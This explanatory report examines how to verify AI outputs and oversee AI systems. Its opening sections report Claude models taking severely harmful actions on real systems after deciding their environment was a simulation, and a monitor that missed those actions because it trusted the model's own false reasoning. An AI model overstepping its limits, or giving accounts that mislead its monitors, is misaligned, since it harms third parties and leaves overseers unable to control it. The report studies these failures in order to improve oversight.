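The model's view of the facts still affected what it did. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one, but always stopped when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real. When the instructions allowed it to quit without penalty, it gave up the task within four turns of losing its original target in every rerun. An indifferent model would have had less reason to quit, so the research model is probably best described as having a belief that mattered to it,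 reached through biased reasoning.

It was more willing than Mythos 5 to admit this. When asked whether it had been biased, it at least partly agreed in every answer, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real. But the question had already described how it had explained away contrary evidence, so in some of these answers it may have just been agreeing with the questioner.

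Anthropic has not run the edited-transcript tests on the early version of Opus 4.6. That model never described its environment as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning steps it treated the systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers the incident less worrying, largely because the model tried to give up. So far, the only evidence of what the model believed is what the model itself wrote, and Anthropic had relied too heavily on that kind of evidence in July.

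### Looking for doubt in the activations

Mythos 5 might have known that the systems were real while writing that they were simulated, so Anthropic used two tools to search its activations for traces of that knowledge. The first measures how similar an activation is to the average activation before a given word. Activations similar to those before words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly more common where the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparable text (8.2%), although it had written no hedge. The second tool, a *natural language autoencoder*, describes activations in ordinary sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, the description indicated that something was real.

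Anthropic regards these results as weak support for hidden doubt and inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions. A model also has to represent a possibility even to consider and reject it, so a trace of "this is real" may not reflect what the model believed. Some descriptions of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions included "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so those descriptions may only have summarised the text.

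### Why simulated repeats can't settle the question

Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents to test more models. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, Mythos 5 wrote that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors.

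This pattern would appear if a model acted only when it sincerely believed that nobody could get hurt, but also if a bias towards acting led it to decide that nobody could. The test can't separate these explanations, and the models in this test were right that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 said the same on the real internet.

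The models may favour the conclusion that they are in a simulation because much of their training takes place in simulations, so that assumption is usually right. This habit could produce a sincere false belief even in a model with no wish to continue the task. But another experiment suggests that pressure to finish a task biases the models' reasoning. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 with more exercises in which the task is impossible and only accepting failure earns a reward. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, that version averaged about 2.8 and the released version about 4.1.

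### A monitor that believed the model

A language model used as a monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions as dangerous when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The monitor had accepted Mythos 5's false description of the situation as fact, the same mistake Anthropic had made in July. This could happen even if Mythos 5 didn't intend to deceive anyone, since a sincere false belief in the transcript would mislead a monitor just as well.

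Hiding the reasoning from the monitor is not a complete remedy, because the same monitor caught the research model only after that model had noticed the harm and written about it. An overseer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, look closely at actions flagged only when the reasoning is hidden, and check whether the model's explanation of those actions is true.

### What outsiders make of it

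The Next Web, in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, argues that the models sincerely believed a false statement about their environment, and mainly blames the way companies commission and build such tests. This is a fair account of how the trouble began. Anthropic now asks testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. But the false statement doesn't explain why Mythos 5 saw a risk of real harm when it chose its plan and overlooked it afterwards, or why it behaved similarly in the UK test, where it had internet access by design.

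Both groups of investigators were examining failures in their own tests and shared findings with each other. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is reviewing the incidents with access to transcripts and staff, but had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026.

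## Who should do the checking, and what should follow from a suspected error?

The best checker can see the evidence and has as little as possible in common with the AI system and its maker. Few checkers meet both conditions, because the maker controls most of the evidence.

When somebody suspects an error, the overseer also has to decide whether a check is worth the effort, what to do in the meantime, and which earlier outputs may contain the same error.

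### What should a checker not share?

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence, whether from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

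This definition mainly concerns outside pressure. An evaluator under no pressure at all can still miss a false belief by sharing it, so an overseer should look at five things a checker might share with the system or its maker:

| What they share | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Training data | Both have learned the same falsehood |
| The model itself | The checker accepts errors it would have made |
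| An account of events | The checker takes the system's description as fact, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5 |
| Money | An unwelcome finding could cost the checker its income |
| Control over publication | The checker finds the error, but the maker keeps it private |

An error is harder to find when the checker relies on the same data, model or account of events as the developer. Any errors the checker does find are less likely to be reported if the developer funds it or controls what it publishes. For example, a charity that takes no money from a developer but uses the developer's model to read all the evidence can report freely, but it will tend to miss the errors that model makes.

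### How do different checkers compare?

| Checker | Usual access | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Models, activations, logs and staff | Developer | Developer |
| Paid contractor | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the developer | Depends on the contract |
| Government institute | Models that developers agree to share | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreements |
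| Nonprofit evaluator | Depends on the agreement | Donors | Depends on the agreement |
| Outside researcher | The public product | Universities and grants | The researcher |

Internal teams can run tests that outsiders can't, as Anthropic's did after the cyber incidents. But Anthropic alone decided to re-examine its first explanation and publish the results.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out the policy of one paid evaluator. Apollo generally charges a market rate, refuses work if the fee depends on the result, and removes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. These rules don't remove the incentive to report favorable results, since a contractor that repeatedly reports problems may not be hired again.

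*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) goes further and recommends that companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. This would remove most of the evaluator's fear of losing a client, but not political or ideological bias, which the paper describes as harder to identify than a financial interest.

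Public funding doesn't make an institute independent if others run its tests. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. In one, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. No document records Kenya running a model. Kenya might have been able to repeat the tests alone, but a checker who can't rerun a test has little way to investigate a suspicious result. Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects, where evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure had partial independence at most.

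METR, the nonprofit reviewing the Claude incidents, is funded mainly by donations. According to its page About METR, it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use a large amount of free model credits from these companies. Adan and colleagues count such credits as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. METR also uses the credits to do some of its research with models made by the companies it evaluates.

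Outside researchers usually have the most freedom to publish but the least access to models. Adan and colleagues note that they risk losing that access, or facing legal threats, if they probe a model. Limited access may be enough to find ordinary factual errors. The auditors of Apple's on-device model found more than 2,000 confident errors through the public interface, because the right answers existed outside Apple. But to find errors in a company's private tests, outsiders need transcripts that only the company can provide.

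Developers mostly decide when to use outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are leading AI companies, says these assessments can confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to judge when that is.

### METR's agreement with Anthropic

The agreement that Anthropic announced in September 2026 gives METR eight weeks to investigate the four cyber incidents, and the two can agree to extend that time. METR can read transcripts from both within and outside the period of the incidents, and can question employees, who may share confidential information.

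Anthropic found an error while preparing for an outside review by METR, before METR had published anything. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

METR's income doesn't depend on what it finds, and it can compare Anthropic's account of events with the records. It is more limited by time. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity, so a small team can study them closely. But Anthropic later widened its own search to 481 million transcripts. A person who read one a minute for eight 40-hour weeks would finish about 19,000, or 0.004%. To look for further incidents in a set that large, METR would have to take a sample or use an AI model that might share the system's errors. METR also needs Anthropic's consent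 to extend its review, although the company says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

METR has done other work on quite different terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers part of Anthropic's assessment of its own risks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

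| METR's work | What it could examine | What companies could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies | Their most capable internal models and non-public information | Redact their own information, or leave the pilot silently, but not veto the report |
| Review of misalignment risk | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or veto it (Anthropic did neither) |
| Assessment of research speed | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact it (Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative) |

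Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that it had removed evidence and describe much of what was missing. Readers still have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the best evidence, so they are in much the same position as Goldman's novice.

The terms did leave METR free to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

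An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with developers and that this need affected its choices in the pilot. It contested relatively few redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside companies with access like that of employees. METR tried this in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. A later visit to OpenAI was less satisfactory. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had six days to investigate how OpenAI's models had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. They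 couldn't question the model involved, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators carry out continuous assessments and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators. The arrangement takes up staff time and exposes trade secrets. Companies can limit that exposure by supervising evaluators and restricting what they take off the premises.

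Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels. The lowest matches the best practice of early 2026. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Ruling out deception would not rule out sincere mistakes. Anthropic apparently believed its explanation in July, so an auditor who tested only for honesty would have passed the company.

### The OpenAI dismissals

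Access to staff helps only if they feel free to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It gave no further details of what they had done.

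The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside monitors.

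OpenAI may have been responding to a serious breach, but it has published too little for outsiders to tell who is right. Either way, employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably tell an evaluator less. A company can reduce that uncertainty by agreeing in advance what staff may disclose and giving them those rules in writing.

### Do the rules ask for truth or for a process?

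Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes fairly close to requiring evidence that a system's outputs are true. "High-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must be appropriately accurate, and their providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions. Producing these figures requires comparing the system's outputs with correct answers, but the figures are averages, so they don't identify which outputs are wrong.

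Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. It doesn't set a share of errors that they must catch. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied both duties to uses such as hiring from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These evaluators must produce new evidence about serious risks from a model, but they need not test whether its everyday answers are true.

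An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with its safety provisions. Such an audit mainly tests whether a developer follows a process, and a developer could follow its published safety plan exactly even if the plan is based on a false belief about what its models do.

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that each of its factual claims has, or is likely to have, supporting evidence. Lawyers rely on a review process to meet this duty, and that process can miss errors, as Sullivan & Cromwell's did when it missed the AI hallucinations in the firm's motion.

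### Would a separate judging layer help?

In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) argues that a company which judges its own AI system isn't governing it. A football team can't referee its own match, and drivers can't issue themselves licences, because both activities require a judge other than the party being judged. Sawaf finds a similar weakness in outside regulation, because regulators learn about AI systems through the companies' reports and cooperation.

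The proposed remedy is a judging layer outside the provider's control but connected to the system while it runs. Outside authorities could see what the system does and inspect the layer's decisions. Sawaf cites financial auditors and drug regulators as evidence that outsiders can have deep access to an organisation without belonging to it.

The main objection is Seifried's, that an outside layer with no better evidence than the system only moves the problem up a level. A neutral referee who stands behind a player still can't see the foul. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, and a checking model detects 60 of them but shares the other 40:

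| Arrangement | Errors detected | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs the checking model and ignores half its findings to save time | 60 | 30 |
| An outside body runs the same model and acts on every finding | 60 | 60 |
| The outside body also checks source documents, which expose 30 of the shared errors | 90 | 90 |

Separation doubles the number of corrections here because the company can no longer ignore a finding. It leaves the 40 shared errors uncorrected, since only new evidence can expose them. Financial auditors get such evidence by asking the bank to confirm a company's balance instead of relying on the company's ledger.

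Sawaf holds that an oversight arrangement must cover every kind of threat and that partial coverage doesn't count. An outside layer would also fail this standard if it shared any of the system's false beliefs. The standard seems too strict, because correcting 60 errors in the example is clearly better than correcting 30.

The same objection applies to the body that Brundage and colleagues propose to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies. This body could find errors that auditors share with developers if it repeated some of the auditors' tests or compared their past conclusions with later events, but it would probably miss those errors if it only read the auditors' reports.

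### When is a check worth its cost?

Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the share of errors that a check detects, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong output, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the overseer pays *c* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from the errors it misses. The check is worthwhile if that total is smaller than *pL*, which simplifies to

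$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, a check detects 60% of errors, and each error costs $10,000. Checking one output is then worth up to 0.02 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $120.

This assumes that a detected error costs nothing to fix and that the check never rejects a right answer. If each fix costs $1,000, the check saves $9,000 per detected error, and its value drops to $108. If it also rejects 5% of right answers, at a cost of $500 each, its value drops by another $24.50, to $83.50.

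When there is no sign of an error, the overseer can only use a general error rate for *p*, such as the rate on known-answer items. Any warning, such as disagreement from a second model, changes the calculation. If that disagreement raises the chance of an error from 2% to 20%, the same check is worth $1,200.

The rule can also be used to calculate the value of an independent second check. Among 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, the first check detects 12 and passes 988 outputs, of which eight, or 0.8%, are wrong. A second check that detects 60% of those eight errors is worth about $49 per output. If it relies on the same faulty document as the first, it will detect none of them and is worth nothing.

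A clean record may not justify skipping a check when the possible loss is very large. After 300 known-answer items without an error, the true error rate could still be almost 1%. At that rate, if an error would cost $10 million, a check that detects 60% of errors could be worth nearly $60,000. If the loss would ruin the organisation or kill someone, average dollar losses are a poor guide, and the overseer should be willing to pay more than the formula gives.

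### Acting before the answer is known

An overseer who suspects an error should pass the question to someone with better evidence or with the power to stop the action. A manager who has read only the same output as the reviewer can add little more than another opinion. For a doubtful contract clause, the reviewer might check the signed original before asking a specialist lawyer, since the cheaper check may settle the matter.

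Charnock and colleagues recommend making a senior safety employee formally accountable for responding to evaluators' findings about how a developer controls its models. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government body if that fails. Evaluators need to know this route beforehand, because the person they report to may be responsible for the mistake.

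While a suspected error is unresolved, the overseer can favor reversible actions. Suppose a model reports that 5,000 customer records are duplicates and recommends deleting them. If the model is wrong, deleting the records would cost $10,000, while archiving and later restoring them would cost $300. At the error and detection rates used above, archiving instead of deleting reduces the value of a check from $120 to $3.60.

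Archiving records instead of deleting them helps only if somebody notices the mistake while the archive still exists. If nobody checks before the company empties the archive after a month, the loss is the same as if it had deleted the records immediately. A reversible action therefore needs a date for checking the result, preferably against evidence that wasn't available at the start, such as complaints from customers whose accounts have disappeared.

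### Tracing earlier outputs

A system with a stable false belief has probably acted on it before, so correcting the latest answer isn't enough. Suppose a pharmacist discovers that a model wrongly believes two medicines are safe to take together. The overseer can proceed as follows:

1. Find out which versions of the model make the error, and when people used them.
2. Search the records for every case in which the belief could have mattered.
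3. Check the cases that could cause the most harm before the others.
4. Tell the people who relied on the wrong outputs, and correct any records that contain them.
5. Add the question, in several forms, to the known-answer items for later versions.

The overseer should look for every patient who takes both medicines, whatever the model wrote about them. Searching for the false sentence would miss the most dangerous cases, because a model that believes the combination is safe may approve a prescription without ever mentioning an interaction.

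Anthropic's search for further cyber incidents shows how hard checking is on a large scale. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic also notified everyone affected by the four.

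The four known incidents serve as known-answer items for the search, but four is very few. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about them when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident. Because Claude did the second review, it may have accepted a false account that another Claude model gave of its own actions. A stronger test would plant disguised incidents among the transcripts and have people read a random sample of the transcripts Claude cleared.

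Tracing is possible only while the records exist. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to retain the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If the pharmacist discovers the false belief after a year and the logs are gone, the overseer may have to contact every patient who was prescribed both medicines.
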